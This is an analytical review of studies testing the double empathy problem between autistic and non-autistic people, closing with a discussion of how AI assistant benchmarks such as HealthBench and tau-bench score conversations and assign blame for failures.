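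This explanation is only partly convincing. The new sample came from three sites, and 31 per cent of its autistic members were non-binary, compared with 3 people out of 36 in the original. But ages varied slightly more in the original sample, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of about 13 years against 11, and so did the autistic participants' IQs, with a standard deviation of 17 points against 15.5. In both experiments, the researchers also ordered each chain by age and kept switches of gender to a minimum, so neighbours in a chain were more alike than the sample as a whole. Variety among participants adds scatter to the scores, which can hide an average difference but does not remove it. If ordinary human variety is enough to hide the effect of neurotype, that effect is probably modest in most conversations outside the laboratory.

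Crompton and colleagues discuss four changes of method: a new story, a video of a man reading it instead of a researcher telling it live, an added factual passage, and shorter chains. They argue that these should have affected all three types of chain alike, which seems fair. They omit a fifth change, which affected only the mixed chains: half of these now began with an autistic person. The 2020 shortfall was already present at the first telling, so this change is an obvious one to examine. Comparing the mixed chains by who started them would help, although with only nine in each group, the comparison could miss any difference that wasn't large.

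The researchers also suggest that masking may have affected the results. The autistic participants averaged 29 years old, compared with 37 in the original experiment, and autistic people report masking less as they get older. The younger participants may have worked harder to fit in, which would have improved the scores of the mixed chains. Neither experiment measured masking, so this is a guess, but the researchers name a questionnaire that future studies could use to test it.

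Another explanation is that the first result was largely luck. It rested on three mixed chains with weak starts, and the larger study, which had eighteen mixed chains with varied starts, did not reproduce it. The larger study deserves much more weight, and its results put the best estimate of the mismatch effect on retelling a passage at about zero, at least for people like the participants. They were all speaking adults who volunteered for research, and most had above-average IQs.

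A diffusion chain may be a weak test of the double empathy problem. The misunderstanding over "Why?" arose because the words left the speaker's purpose open, whereas a list of things that happen to a bear leaves much less to infer. Crompton and colleagues also note that real conversations are more interactive than their task. But these limitations apply equally to the 2020 experiment, which used the same kind of story and scoring, so anyone who took that result as support for Milton's idea has to accept this one as evidence against it.

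### Building a dog without many words

In *Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment*, Wilks, Foster and colleagues (2025) used a task that depends less on language. The first person in each chain watched a video of a researcher shaping a Rubik's Twist, a puzzle toy made of 24 connected wedges, into a dog. They practised for a minute, then had up to three minutes to show the next person how to do it. The score was the percentage of wedges in the right position.

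The study had 310 participants in 54 chains at the same three universities, and half the mixed chains started with an autistic person. The participants were almost certainly the same people as in the replication, since the autistic groups in the two studies have the same size, mean age and proportion of women. The study therefore shows what happens when the task changes, but not whether the results hold in a different sample.

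As with the story, the type of chain made no significant difference. Compared with non-autistic chains, autistic chains scored 8.7 points higher and mixed chains 6.7 points higher. Halfway between the two matched types would be 4.3 points higher, so the mixed chains did slightly better than the halfway rule predicts. However, the margin of error is larger than these differences, so the order of the three types could be due to chance.

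Wilks and colleagues suggest that mixed pairs may have coped with the dog task because it relied less on language, where autistic and non-autistic styles differ most. This is reasonable on its own, but the mixed chains had no measurable trouble with the two spoken passages either, so there is no difference between the tasks for language to explain. The dog task is also a less pure test of communication because, as the researchers say, someone could find the right shape by trial and error and make a better dog than their teacher's.

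### One partner describes, the other chooses

In a chain, a listener may interrupt, but the teller does nearly all the work of communicating and then leaves. In other experiments, both people are responsible for getting a single answer right. One sees an abstract figure, often a tangram made of geometric pieces, and describes it so that the other can pick it out or put it in the right position. Because the figures have no ready names, the partners have to agree on what to call them. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs used a task of this kind to study repair, and it is closer than retelling to how people build common ground.

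The largest of these studies is by Geelhand, Papastamou and colleagues (2024), who tested 134 adults in 23 autistic, 23 non-autistic and 21 mixed pairs. The two people in each pair were of the same sex and did not know each other's neurotype. They worked online, once by typing and once by speaking without video. One person, the Director, told the other, the Matcher, how to rearrange a set of abstract images, and the researchers recorded how long this took and how many words the Director used.

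Non-autistic pairs finished faster than both autistic and mixed pairs, whether typing or speaking. This resembles the weaker-member pattern in the previous section, in which one slower partner is enough to slow the pair. The mixed pairs may well have been slower than the midpoint between the autistic and non-autistic pairs, but the researchers report no advantage for autistic pairs over mixed ones. The result therefore fails the stricter test, and a one-sided account explains the speed difference well enough.

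The word counts are harder to explain with a one-sided account. In mixed pairs, autistic Directors used more words than non-autistic Directors. Geelhand and colleagues conclude that the mismatch itself leads autistic adults to speak and write differently, even when they can't see their partner and don't know the partner's neurotype. In the typed version, they could respond only to what their partner wrote and when. The extra words might be a sign of difficulty, or of an autistic person taking more trouble to help a partner who seemed not to follow. Time and word counts are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

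*Communication Efficiency in Autism is Unaffected by Neurotype Match*, a preprint, has a smaller sample but a better design for this question. Its 62 participants did a figure-ordering task twice, once with a partner of their own neurotype and once with a partner of the other, in 14 autistic, 14 non-autistic and 30 mixed pairs. Observing each person with two partners partly meets the requirements of the social relations model, because a slow or wordy participant is slow or wordy in both conditions. All the pairs became more efficient with practice, but matched pairs were no more efficient than mixed pairs, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The preprint describes this as a challenge to the theory, while noting that autistic people report easier communication with one another.

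### Words and silences

Two further studies focused on the conversation itself rather than the outcome of the task. In *Implications of Linguistic Convergence and Divergence*, Jameson and Bean (2025) asked 33 autistic and 37 non-autistic adults to play Twenty Questions and identify tangrams over a video call, in matched or mixed pairs. They measured whether the partners' language became more similar in grammar and meaning.

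Autistic pairs converged more in grammar than non-autistic pairs did over the whole conversation, though neither task showed a difference by itself. The language of mixed pairs grew less similar in meaning as they went on, while the language of matched pairs did not change significantly. This is the mismatch pattern, in which both kinds of matched pair behave alike and mixed pairs behave differently. But the measure is of similarity in language, and people can understand each other while talking about different things. Some divergence may even be useful in a game where one person asks and the other answers.

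Poursoroush, Buder and Jameson (2026), in *Turn-Taking Transitions in Conversations*, timed the exchanges in 34 pairs over Zoom as one person described a tangram and the other picked it from four. There were 10 autistic, 11 non-autistic and 13 mixed pairs, and nobody was told which kind of pair they were in. The table of participants comes from Jameson and Bean, so the two studies probably share most of their participants and cannot count as independent support for each other.

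Comparing the measures with the halfway point shows that some of them fit different patterns. Backchannels are short responses, such as "mm-hmm", during the other person's turn. Simultaneous talk is speech during the other person's turn that doesn't interrupt it.

| Measure | Autistic pairs | Non-autistic pairs | Halfway | Mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between turns (milliseconds) | 922 | 912 | 917 | 1,026 |
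| Backchannels per exchange of turns | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Simultaneous talk per exchange of turns | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.015 |

The gaps between turns show the clearest effect of mismatch in any of these joint tasks. Autistic pairs and non-autistic pairs waited almost equally long before replying, and mixed pairs waited about a tenth of a second longer than either. Backchannels, such as "mm-hm", seem to depend more on each person's own habits, since mixed pairs used them at a rate roughly halfway between those of the two matched groups. Simultaneous talk was least common in mixed pairs, but it was rare in all pairs, and only the difference from autistic pairs was significant. Delays on a video call can also cause it.

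It is unclear whether the longer gaps did any harm. Poursoroush and colleagues suggest that people in mixed pairs needed more time to interpret each other, or held back out of politeness. They tested whether features such as overlaps, backchannels and laughter predicted how accurately or quickly the pairs did the task, but they do not list gap length among those features. The only reliable difference they found between mixed and matched pairs was that autistic pairs took longer than mixed pairs when there was little simultaneous talk. They nevertheless present lower accuracy in mixed pairs as an established finding, without citing the 2025 replication.

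Autistic pairs and non-autistic pairs left near-equal gaps between turns in the Zoom study, but this may not hold in other settings. Wehrle, Spaniol and colleagues (2026), in *Consistently longer silent gaps in autistic speaker pairs across three conversational contexts*, recorded 9 autistic and 14 non-autistic pairs of German speakers face to face. Each pair spent ten minutes getting to know each other, ten on a tangram task and ten discussing the task. The average gap, with overlaps counted as negative, was 512 milliseconds for autistic pairs and 188 for non-autistic pairs. The difference appeared in all three conversations and was largest when the pairs were getting acquainted. In an earlier study that Wehrle and colleagues cite, a screen kept partners from seeing each other, and autistic pairs were slower only at the start. Whether partners can see each other may therefore matter. The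 lag on a video call may matter too, since it could have lengthened everybody's gaps in the Zoom study.

The autistic pairs solved 90 per cent of the tangram sets they attempted, close to the non-autistic pairs' 93 per cent, but got through fewer in the time available (7.6 against 10.8). An evaluator would therefore find a deficit in speed but almost none in accuracy. Wehrle and colleagues prefer to see the slower rhythm as suiting both partners. They could not test for a mismatch because they had no mixed pairs, but they are preparing to record some.

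The timings reported by Wehrle and colleagues suggest how a harmless pause could cause misunderstanding between an autistic and a non-autistic speaker. According to research they cite, listeners find silences of 700 milliseconds or more unusual, and tend to respond by starting a repair or by taking the silence as a sign of disagreement. A non-autistic partner might therefore rephrase a question when the autistic speaker was only pausing for what they consider an ordinary time to think. Researchers don't yet know whether autistic listeners interpret such pauses more charitably, but the team is preparing an experiment to find out.

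## Reading thoughts, feelings and rapport across neurotypes

A person can repeat a story accurately without knowing what the storyteller was thinking. In the exchange over "Why?", the supervisor heard the word correctly but misjudged the thought behind it. Psychologists study mistakes like this with the empathic accuracy task. They film someone, ask that person what they were thinking or feeling at particular moments, and then ask viewers to guess. Viewers score higher the closer their guesses come to the filmed person's own report.

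Here the person on film supplies the right answer, whereas in the puppet play the researchers wrote it into the story. This means researchers can also test how well other people read an autistic person. For years, though, they filmed only non-autistic people. Autistic viewers tended to score lower, but they could have been worse at reading people in general or only at reading non-autistic people.

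### Guessing a stranger's thoughts

De Laet, Nijhof and Wiersema (2026) filmed autistic people too, for *Inferring Thoughts by and of Individuals With and Without Autism*, a study in the journal *Autism*. They paired five autistic adults with five non-autistic adults and secretly filmed each pair getting acquainted and then working out the rules of a game. Afterwards, each person watched the recording and wrote down what they had been thinking at the time. The final film contained 38 of these thoughts.

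The viewers were 55 autistic and 51 non-autistic adults in Belgium, and nobody told them that some of the people on film were autistic. They saw every clip twice, and the second time the film stopped at each of the 38 thoughts, a red circle appeared around the person who'd had it, and the viewer guessed what it was. Four raters, one of them autistic, gave each guess 0, 1 or 2 points for how well it matched the thought.

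Non-autistic viewers guessed more accurately than autistic viewers, whether the people on film were autistic or not. Autistic viewers had no advantage with autistic people, so there was no sign of a mismatch effect, and the result also fails the stricter test. As De Laet and colleagues point out, a mismatch with the people on film can't explain the autistic viewers' lower scores here. This is the clearest evidence so far that autistic people have a difficulty that doesn't depend on whom they are reading, at least when they are watching strangers on film.

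The study has two weaknesses that could hide a mismatch. All the clips showed mixed pairs, so the autistic people in them may have been masking, which could have made them harder for autistic viewers to read. The researchers also left out the thoughts that a separate group of autistic and non-autistic raters had judged most and least likely in context. This sensibly avoided guesses that were trivially easy or nearly impossible, but the thoughts that mixed pairs misread may well be those that seem unlikely to one side, as the employee's wish for a reason seemed unlikely to the supervisor.

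Everyone was better at reading thoughts from the game than thoughts from the free conversation, presumably because the game gave clues. Scores were 2.6 times as high for the game as for the conversation when the person on film was non-autistic, but only 1.5 times as high when the person was autistic. De Laet and colleagues suggest that autistic people's thoughts may follow the situation less closely and so be harder to predict from it.

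Viewers of both neurotypes said that the autistic people were harder to read, but they were not significantly less accurate at guessing their thoughts. The study filmed only five people of each neurotype, so it could easily have missed a real difference in accuracy. Still, people may be poor judges of how well they read others.

The viewers also guessed how enjoyable and how forced each person had found the conversation. Their average error was 5.33 points on a 16-point scale, slightly smaller than the 5.65 expected from chance. The researchers report that the guesses were no better than chance, but their own figures suggest otherwise, and they seem to have tested for a difference in the wrong direction. Either way, the viewers were very bad at judging how a conversation felt to the people in it.

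### Following someone's emotions

Emotions change from moment to moment, so some empathic accuracy studies ask viewers to move a rating up and down while somebody talks. Rum and colleagues (2026), in *Nuances of Double Empathy in Autistic and Non-Autistic People*, filmed five autistic and five non-autistic adults telling stories from their own lives. Each of 141 autistic and 94 non-autistic viewers watched one storyteller of each neurotype and rated how positive or negative the person was feeling, along with 12 specific emotions. The researchers compared these ratings with the storytellers' own.

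Autistic viewers were not significantly less accurate overall, in contrast to De Laet and colleagues' results. They also did relatively better than non-autistic viewers with autistic storytellers, as Milton's idea predicts, but the effect was small (d = 0.13, about an eighth of a standard deviation) and just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Rum and colleagues generously call this partial support for the theory, but it is better described as a reason to run a larger study.

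The same viewers also rated their own empathy, and the autistic group scored about two-thirds of a standard deviation lower. They seem to have underestimated themselves. A questionnaire on self-rated empathy could therefore show a deficit in autistic people that a test of accuracy does not.

Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues (2024), in *Do you feel me?*, asked 81 adults from the general population to follow the emotions of two autistic and two non-autistic narrators. The score was the correlation between the viewer's ratings and the narrator's, where 1 means that the ratings rose and fell together perfectly. For happy stories, it averaged 0.87 with non-autistic narrators and 0.78 with autistic ones. For sad stories, the averages were 0.91 and 0.86. Scores did not differ reliably for anger, fear or neutral stories, and viewers were equally good at naming the emotions of both kinds of narrator.

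This evidence that people struggle to empathise accurately with autistic people is weaker than Cheang and colleagues suggest when they call it "compelling". The study had only two autistic narrators, and the difference might arise because those two happened to be hard to follow. As the researchers acknowledge, the study also had no group of diagnosed autistic viewers, so its results cannot support either the deficit account or the mismatch account over the other. Viewers with more autistic traits were no better with the autistic narrators, but this is only mild evidence against a benefit of similarity, because even the group with the most traits had trait scores well below the average for diagnosed autistic people.

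### Moving triangles in Britain and Japan

Some researchers remove faces and voices and ask people to express a state of mind through movement. In a 2016 study by Edey and colleagues, autistic and non-autistic adults animated two triangles to show one coaxing, mocking, seducing or surprising the other. Non-autistic viewers were better at interpreting animations made by non-autistic people than those made by autistic people, while autistic viewers did about equally well with both.

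Schuster, Okamoto and colleagues (2025), in *A cross-cultural examination of bi-directional mentalising in autistic and non-autistic adults*, repeated the experiment with 49 adults in Britain and 48 in Japan, about half of them autistic. The participants dragged two triangles around a tablet to show arguing, surprising or teasing, or an action such as following. Months later, they watched other people's animations and rated from 0 to 100 how well each of six words described each animation. The score was the rating for the correct word minus the average for the other five, so someone who couldn't tell which word was correct would score about zero.

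The table shows average scores for arguing, surprising and teasing, calculated from Schuster and colleagues' estimates. People watched animations from their own country.

| Viewer and maker of the animation | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Non-autistic viewer, non-autistic maker | 22.6 | 32.1 |
| Non-autistic viewer, autistic maker | 15.5 | 32.3 |
| Autistic viewer, non-autistic maker | 14.3 | 38.4 |
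| Autistic viewer, autistic maker | 10.2 | 35.3 |
| Average of the matched combinations | 16.4 | 33.7 |
| Average of the mixed combinations | 14.9 | 35.4 |
| Mismatch effect | 1.5 | −1.7 |

Both autistic and non-autistic British viewers scored lower with animations made by autistic people, though the difference was less certain for autistic viewers. Schuster and colleagues emphasise the non-autistic viewers' result and count it as support for moving beyond deficit models. But the mismatch effect is only 1.5 points, with a plausible range of about −2 to 5. Non-autistic viewers also read the autistic people's animations better than autistic viewers did, so the British result fails the stricter test. It looks much more like the deficit pattern, in which scores drop when the viewer is autistic and drop again when the maker is autistic.

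The Japanese results are a problem for both accounts. They showed no mismatch effect and no autistic deficit, as autistic viewers scored at least as well as non-autistic viewers. Schuster and colleagues doubt that Japanese autistic adults are unusually good at reading minds, and think it more likely that the test, which was developed in the West, does not measure the same ability in Japan. If so, a low score in Britain may partly reflect local habits of expressing feelings through movement.

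The British data contained one sign that similarity helps. Viewers, autistic or not, did better with animations whose movements were about as jerky as their own. The effect was small, and the researchers did not find it in Japan. It suggests that two people can be well matched in a particular habit without sharing a neurotype, or share a neurotype and still be badly matched.

### Faces and first impressions

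Earlier studies of facial expressions also show that being hard to read is different from being mismatched. Cheang and colleagues describe a study in which non-autistic observers were worse at recognising emotions in photographs of autistic people than in photographs of non-autistic people. Autistic observers had just as much trouble with the photographs of autistic people. If everybody finds autistic faces harder to read, this is a speaker effect in the social relations model, meaning that it comes from the person photographed.

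In another study they describe, viewers watched silent clips of people hearing a joke, being told a story, receiving compliments or being kept waiting. The viewers had more trouble working out what was happening to the autistic people, although they rated them as just as expressive as the non-autistic people in three of the four situations. The autistic people's faces evidently showed something that the viewers did not know how to interpret. But findings on expressions vary. In one experiment, observers recognised anger more accurately on autistic faces than on non-autistic ones.

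People also form opinions of autistic people quickly. In *Non-autistic observers both detect and demonstrate the double empathy problem*, 102 non-autistic students watched five-minute conversations between men who had just met. Although the students did not know who was autistic, they rated the autistic men as more awkward, less likeable, less trustworthy and less intelligent, and were less interested in spending time with them.

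The men's conversation partners rated them as more likeable than the students did. On a four-point scale, the students' ratings were 0.57 points lower than the partners' for autistic men and 0.31 points lower for non-autistic men. Talking to someone may therefore soften a bad impression, although the partners and students also differed in other ways. For instance, the students were mostly women, while the partners were all men.

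The students enjoyed watching mixed pairs least, giving them 3.90 out of 8, compared with 4.17 for autistic pairs and 4.83 for non-autistic pairs. The mixed pairs' rating is below the halfway point of 4.50, which fits the claim in the article's title that observers "detect" the double empathy problem. But the difference between mixed and autistic pairs was not significant, so the ratings do not show that autistic pairs got on better.

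Harsh first impressions of autistic people seem to depend on how they look and sound, because the impressions disappear when raters read only a transcript. Crompton and colleagues note that autistic observers also tend to rate autistic people on video less favourably, so the problem is not simply one neurotype misjudging the other. Autistic people can also learn the majority's idea of normal behaviour.

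### How the conversations felt to the people in them

The evidence for a two-sided failure is thin so far, but it is much stronger when researchers ask people about their own experience. Sheppard, Webb and Wilkinson (2023) surveyed 139 autistic and 209 non-autistic adults about how well they could read other people, in *Mindreading beliefs in same- and cross-neurotype interactions*. Both groups believed they read their own group better. Non-autistic people rated themselves far higher than autistic people did at reading non-autistic minds, but autistic people rated themselves at least as highly as non-autistic people did at reading autistic minds. Participants also thought people of their own neurotype read them better.

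These are beliefs, and some may be guesses, since the researchers told participants with little experience of one of the groups to answer based on what they thought such conversations would be like. The beliefs can still have consequences, because someone who expects to be misunderstood may say less or avoid the conversation.

In *Navigating Mixed-Neurotype Dialogue* (Miller, Conner and colleagues, 2026), 154 autistic adults aged 18 to 35 explained what makes conversation easy or hard. They often described talk with autistic friends as direct, and said they understood each other and could be themselves. They mentioned vague wording, figures of speech, sarcasm and tone of voice when describing talk with non-autistic friends. One participant described having to do "mental gymnastics" to follow passive-aggressive remarks.

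Neurotype was far from the only factor. More than half said their surroundings at least somewhat affected their ability to communicate, and many described losing words in loud or busy places. About 62 per cent had difficulty talking to people in authority. One said their thoughts were "taken up with how I am performing rather than the conversation at hand". Most bosses and officials are non-autistic, as are most strangers in a noisy shop, so in daily life it is hard to separate the effect of the other person's neurotype from those of power and noise.

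Researchers can control for some of this by having strangers talk in the same room and then rate their rapport, meaning how connected and at ease they felt. Several studies use the same five questions about how enjoyable, easy, successful, friendly and awkward the interaction was. Each answer runs from 0 to 100, with the awkwardness score reversed, for a total of up to 500.

The original Edinburgh chains provided strong evidence of a mismatch in rapport. According to *Investigating Markers of Rapport in Autistic and Nonautistic Interactions*, average rapport scores were 406 for non-autistic pairs, 375 for autistic pairs and 333 for mixed pairs. The mixed pairs scored 57 points below the midpoint between the two matched-pair averages and significantly below the autistic pairs, so this result passes the stricter test. The drop was larger for autistic people, who gave an average of 290 in mixed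 pairs, about 85 points lower than in matched pairs. Non-autistic people gave an average of 374, about 32 points lower than in matched pairs.

The 2025 replication found weaker effects. Storytellers' ratings were 35.8 points lower in mixed chains than in non-autistic chains, and 33.3 points lower in autistic chains. Listeners' ratings were 22.3 points lower in mixed chains and 20.8 points lower in autistic chains, although the difference for autistic listeners was not quite significant. Mixed chains were again below the midpoint between autistic and non-autistic chains, but only 1.5 to 2.5 points below autistic chains, a trivial difference on a scale of 500 that fails the stricter test.

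Crompton and colleagues call the difference between autistic and mixed chains "negligible" in their results. But in their discussion they write that autistic people "particularly enjoyed" talking to one another and that people preferred to learn from someone of their own neurotype. The coefficients support neither of these later statements, and they show that rapport was highest when nobody in the chain was autistic.

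Efthimiou, Lewis and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic status influences rapport and communicative behaviours in dyadic interactions*, recorded 54 pairs of strangers in five-minute conversations with no set task. Autistic participants gave an average rating of 360, and non-autistic participants gave 423. The autistic participants rated autistic partners (366) and non-autistic partners (355) almost equally. Their ratings were therefore lower with both kinds of partner, as we would expect from a one-sided difference.

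### Does knowing the diagnosis explain the gap?

Many autistic people say they understand each other better, but the accuracy tests mostly do not find this. De Laet and colleagues tentatively suggest that knowing the other person's diagnosis may explain the difference. They point out that in every study they regard as clearly supporting a same-neurotype advantage, the participants knew who was autistic. Their own viewers did not know, and were bad at working it out. Five of the ten people on film were autistic. Autistic viewers picked out about four on average and non-autistic viewers about three, and neither group was significantly better at choosing the right ones.

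Knowledge might give people a sense of belonging, which makes a conversation feel better without improving their understanding of it, or it might help them take the other person's point of view and so understand more. Only the sense of belonging would explain the gap, because better understanding should also raise the accuracy scores.

When De Laet and colleagues looked only at viewers who had not suspected that the films included autistic people, the autistic viewers found autistic people harder to read than non-autistic people. Autistic people told Sheppard and colleagues the reverse when the survey specified the other person's neurotype. This contrast fits the idea that knowing someone's neurotype affects how easy they seem to read.

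The most direct evidence comes from conversations recorded by Efthimiou and colleagues, who had told some pairs about each other's diagnostic status. The table gives average rapport relative to autistic pairs who were not told, calculated from the differences reported in the article.

| Kind of pair | Not told | Told |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic | 0 | 91 |
| Non-autistic | 90 | 100 |
| Halfway between the matched pairs | 45 | 95 |
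| Mixed | 131 | 50 |

Among pairs who knew, mixed pairs had the lowest rapport, 45 points below the midpoint, much as in the original Edinburgh chains. Mixed pairs had the highest rapport among those who did not know. Rapport was about 91 points higher in autistic pairs who knew than in those who did not, and about 81 points lower in mixed pairs who knew. Knowing made little difference to non-autistic pairs. If this is right, the apparent mismatch in rapport comes largely from what people believe about each other.

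Caution is warranted because the analysis was exploratory and only six of the mixed pairs had not been told. The article also mistakenly reverses the result for mixed pairs in its discussion and swaps the 90-point and 131-point gaps in its text. The other figures add up only with the gaps as shown in the table. Efthimiou and colleagues attribute the change in mixed pairs to the autistic partner, but the averages they give for this cover all 34 people in the mixed pairs.

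The larger study by Crompton and colleagues gives less dramatic results. People who did not know what kind of chain they were in rated rapport about 18 points lower as tellers and 20 points lower as listeners, and only the result for listeners was significant. The researchers did not randomly assign people to be told or not told. They also chose a statistical model in which knowledge has the same effect in every kind of chain, so it cannot confirm the opposite effects in autistic and mixed pairs. They report that more complicated models fitted only marginally better, which would be surprising if effects as large as those in the table were common. The two studies took place at the same universities over much the same period and may share participants.

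De Laet and colleagues' suggestion explains the accuracy results less well. They note that an effect of knowledge would be hard to detect in the 2025 chains, because the three kinds of chain did not differ. But most people in those chains knew which kind they were in, as everyone did in 2020, so if knowledge were enough to cause a difference, the chains should have differed.

Some evidence for a mismatch also comes from tasks where knowing someone's diagnosis would be of little use. Crompton and colleagues cite research on movement in which autistic observers predicted autistic people's actions better than non-autistic people's, and non-autistic observers showed the opposite pattern. In the tangram conversations over Zoom, mixed pairs left longer gaps between turns even though nobody had told them which kind of pair they were in. These small differences in timing and movement may make a conversation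 feel less smooth.

The gap may also be smaller than it seems, because two people can understand each other equally well in two conversations and find one far more tiring. When autistic people say that talking to one another is easier, they may be correctly reporting that it takes less masking and checking. They may also be thinking of friends, whom they chose partly because they get on with them, while the experiments use strangers.

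Knowing a partner's diagnosis may therefore explain some of the difference in rapport, though the evidence is still slight. In a better test, researchers would tell a random half of the pairs about each other's neurotype, then measure rapport and accuracy in the same conversations. If this knowledge mainly creates a sense of belonging, it should raise rapport in autistic pairs without changing accuracy.

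Any effect of disclosing a diagnosis probably also depends on who hears it. Crompton and colleagues cite earlier work in which non-autistic observers formed better impressions of autistic people when they knew the diagnosis, while autistic observers' impressions did not change. An observer only has to make allowances for the person on the screen, but someone in a conversation also has to decide how to behave, and may become stiff, overcareful or worried about being judged.

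### What each measure can and cannot detect

An empathic accuracy score depends on the person on film as well as on the viewer. According to Cheang and colleagues, about half of autistic people also have alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own emotions. If the person on film misjudges how sad they were, even a perceptive viewer will get a low score. The task can show how far apart two people's assumptions are at the start, but because the viewer cannot ask questions, it cannot show whether they would have sorted out the misunderstanding a few seconds later.

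First impressions have no right answer to compare them with, and nobody checked whether the men the students found less trustworthy actually were. The ratings can show a penalty for seeming autistic, which matters if it stops people from talking to each other, but they don't measure understanding.

Only the people in a conversation can report their rapport, and counting outward signs of it is a poor substitute. In the original Edinburgh chains, autistic pairs nodded and said "mm-hmm" 7.5 times a minute, against 13.6 for non-autistic pairs. Mixed pairs did so 8.8 times a minute but had much lower rapport than autistic pairs, so an observer who judged rapport by these signs would have wrongly ranked the autistic pairs last.

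Self-ratings are hard to compare between people because people use scales differently. Efthimiou and colleagues suggest that autistic people may give lower scores because they have absorbed other people's negative views of them, or because they are less inclined to give the polite answer. Researchers who simply compare autistic and non-autistic people's ratings could therefore mistake a difference in politeness for a difference in rapport. They can largely avoid this by comparing how autistic people rate different partners.

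## How evaluations of AI assistants score a conversation, and whose communication they treat as normal

Psychologists who record two people talking can ask both of them how it went, but evaluators of AI assistants normally give a conversation a single score, which rates the assistant. For example, a user might reply "Why?" to a suggestion about a spreadsheet and get an apology and a different suggestion. To test this exchange, someone has to write the "Why?", a person or program has to send it, and a grader has to decide whether the apology was a mistake.

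When a conversation in such a test fails, the assistant loses the point, even if the user caused the failure. The score therefore treats the user's way of communicating as the standard, although a common complaint is that these tests treat the model's as the standard and the user's as the deviation. Because evaluators know the assistant can lose points for a user's mistakes, they try to remove any user behaviour that could make a competent assistant fail. To do this, they have to decide how a normal user behaves before they count any errors.

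### Fixed prompts and rubrics

In the simplest tests, the evaluator writes the user's messages in advance and the assistant writes one reply. A grader then checks the reply against a rubric, a list of what a good reply should or shouldn't contain. HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, works like this. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of medical AI, it has 5,000 health conversations and physician-written rubrics, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. The best models doubled their average scores within a year, but their worst-case scores were a third lower, and they still didn't reliably handle emergencies or ask for missing context.

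Asking for context is a form of grounding, so a rubric can reward an assistant for checking what the user meant. But the test ends with the assistant's reply, so nobody answers the question and the grader can't see how long a misunderstanding would have lasted. The rubric's author also has to decide beforehand what an unclear message means. An author who reads "Why?" as an objection will give points for an apology, while one who reads it as a request for a reason will deduct them. Physicians who are good at judging whether advice is medically safe may still misjudge what an autistic patient meant by a very literal question.

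Safety tests have the same weakness, and the consequences can be more serious. To test refusals, evaluators write dangerous requests that an assistant should decline and harmless ones that only sound dangerous. Someone who asks bluntly how much of a painkiller is lethal may be at risk, or may want the exact limit to stay well below it, but in the test the evaluator decides which is true. Tests of how assistants respond to distress likewise depend on how evaluators think distressed people write. If every distressed user in a test names a feeling, the test can't show whether an assistant would notice someone with alexithymia who is in crisis but only lists the day's events.

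### A simulated customer

Testing a whole conversation requires a person or a language model to play the user. A well-known example is *τ-bench*, from the customer-service AI company Sierra. It tests agents, meaning assistants that can take actions through software tools, on requests to a shop or an airline. A language model plays the customer, following written instructions about what the customer wants, and the agent must follow the business's policy. When the conversation ends, software compares the shop's or airline's database with the state it should be in. The agent passes if the two match and it has told the customer everything the instructions called for.

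A misunderstanding affects the result only if it leaves a wrong entry in the database or a missing answer, because nobody grades the communication itself. An agent that misread "Why?", apologised and then recovered would pass.

An agent can also fail because the test is faulty. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a public results page, warns that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. Others have since revised the test, but *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version, reports that some tasks still have no solution or no single right answer. The current successor, Sierra's *tau3-bench*, has 375 tasks and adds telephone support and banking.

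The simulated customer makes mistakes too. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) had people mark each place in a conversation where the simulated user broke its instructions, misused a tool or sounded unnatural. They found errors in 47 per cent of the airline conversations and 40 per cent of the retail ones, including errors that made the task impossible in 13 and 12 per cent. In their new telephone-support tasks, the simulated user operates a mock phone, which limits what it can plausibly say. There, 16 per cent of conversations contained errors, and 6 per cent contained errors that made the task impossible. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) reports errors that ruined the task in only 4 of 194 conversations.

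This is progress, because a simulated customer who invents an order number doesn't properly test the agent. But *τ-Knowledge* also counts contradictory demands and goals that drift from the instructions as serious errors. Real customers contradict themselves and change their minds, so removing this behaviour makes the score fairer to the agent but the simulated customer less realistic.

Barres and colleagues also ran the tasks without a user, giving the agent a written summary of the problem and control of both sets of tools. Success rose by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and by 25 for o4-mini. They attribute the difference to the demands of communicating and coordinating with a user. Few evaluations separate poor reasoning from poor conversation this clearly. But the comparison only shows how much worse an agent does when it has to work with a user. The same model played the user throughout,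 so the difference could come from how the agent explains things, how the user interprets them, or the combination of the two.

### Who gets the blame

Sierra's software includes a tool that reads failed conversations and assigns the fault to the user, the agent or the environment, meaning the software and data around them. A language model does the labelling, and Sierra warns that it may make mistakes. A more basic problem is that the tool has no label for fault shared by the user and the agent, so it has to assign a two-sided failure to just one of them. The tool also classifies each fault as a partly completed goal, use of the wrong tool, wrong details given to a tool or an unintended action. It has no category for misunderstanding, although a misunderstanding could cause any of these four faults.

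In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to act as the customer in 18 of the retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They then read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, matched for difficulty, and decided who was at fault. Their labels included one for fault on both sides.

| Who was at fault | Failures with people (out of 45) | Failures with simulated users (out of 45) |
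|---|---|---|
| The user | 28 | 18 |
| The agent | 11 | 22 |
| Both parties | 5 | 1 |
| Something else | 1 | 4 |

The benchmark counts all 90 conversations against the agent, but when Seshadri and colleagues looked for the cause, they mostly blamed the human. The complaint that evaluators treat the model as the standard is therefore wrong about the score but has some merit as a criticism of how they explain it. The researchers say user errors reflect "ambiguity, misunderstandings, or partial compliance", but a message is ambiguous only to a listener who can't tell which meaning is intended, and a different agent might have understood. The researchers blamed both parties in only six conversations, which is too few to compare people with simulated users.

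Some of these user errors were surely real, since the participants were acting out written instructions and some could have forgotten to mention the second item. Outside a study, evaluators have no instructions to check a customer's request against, so these proportions may not hold for ordinary users.

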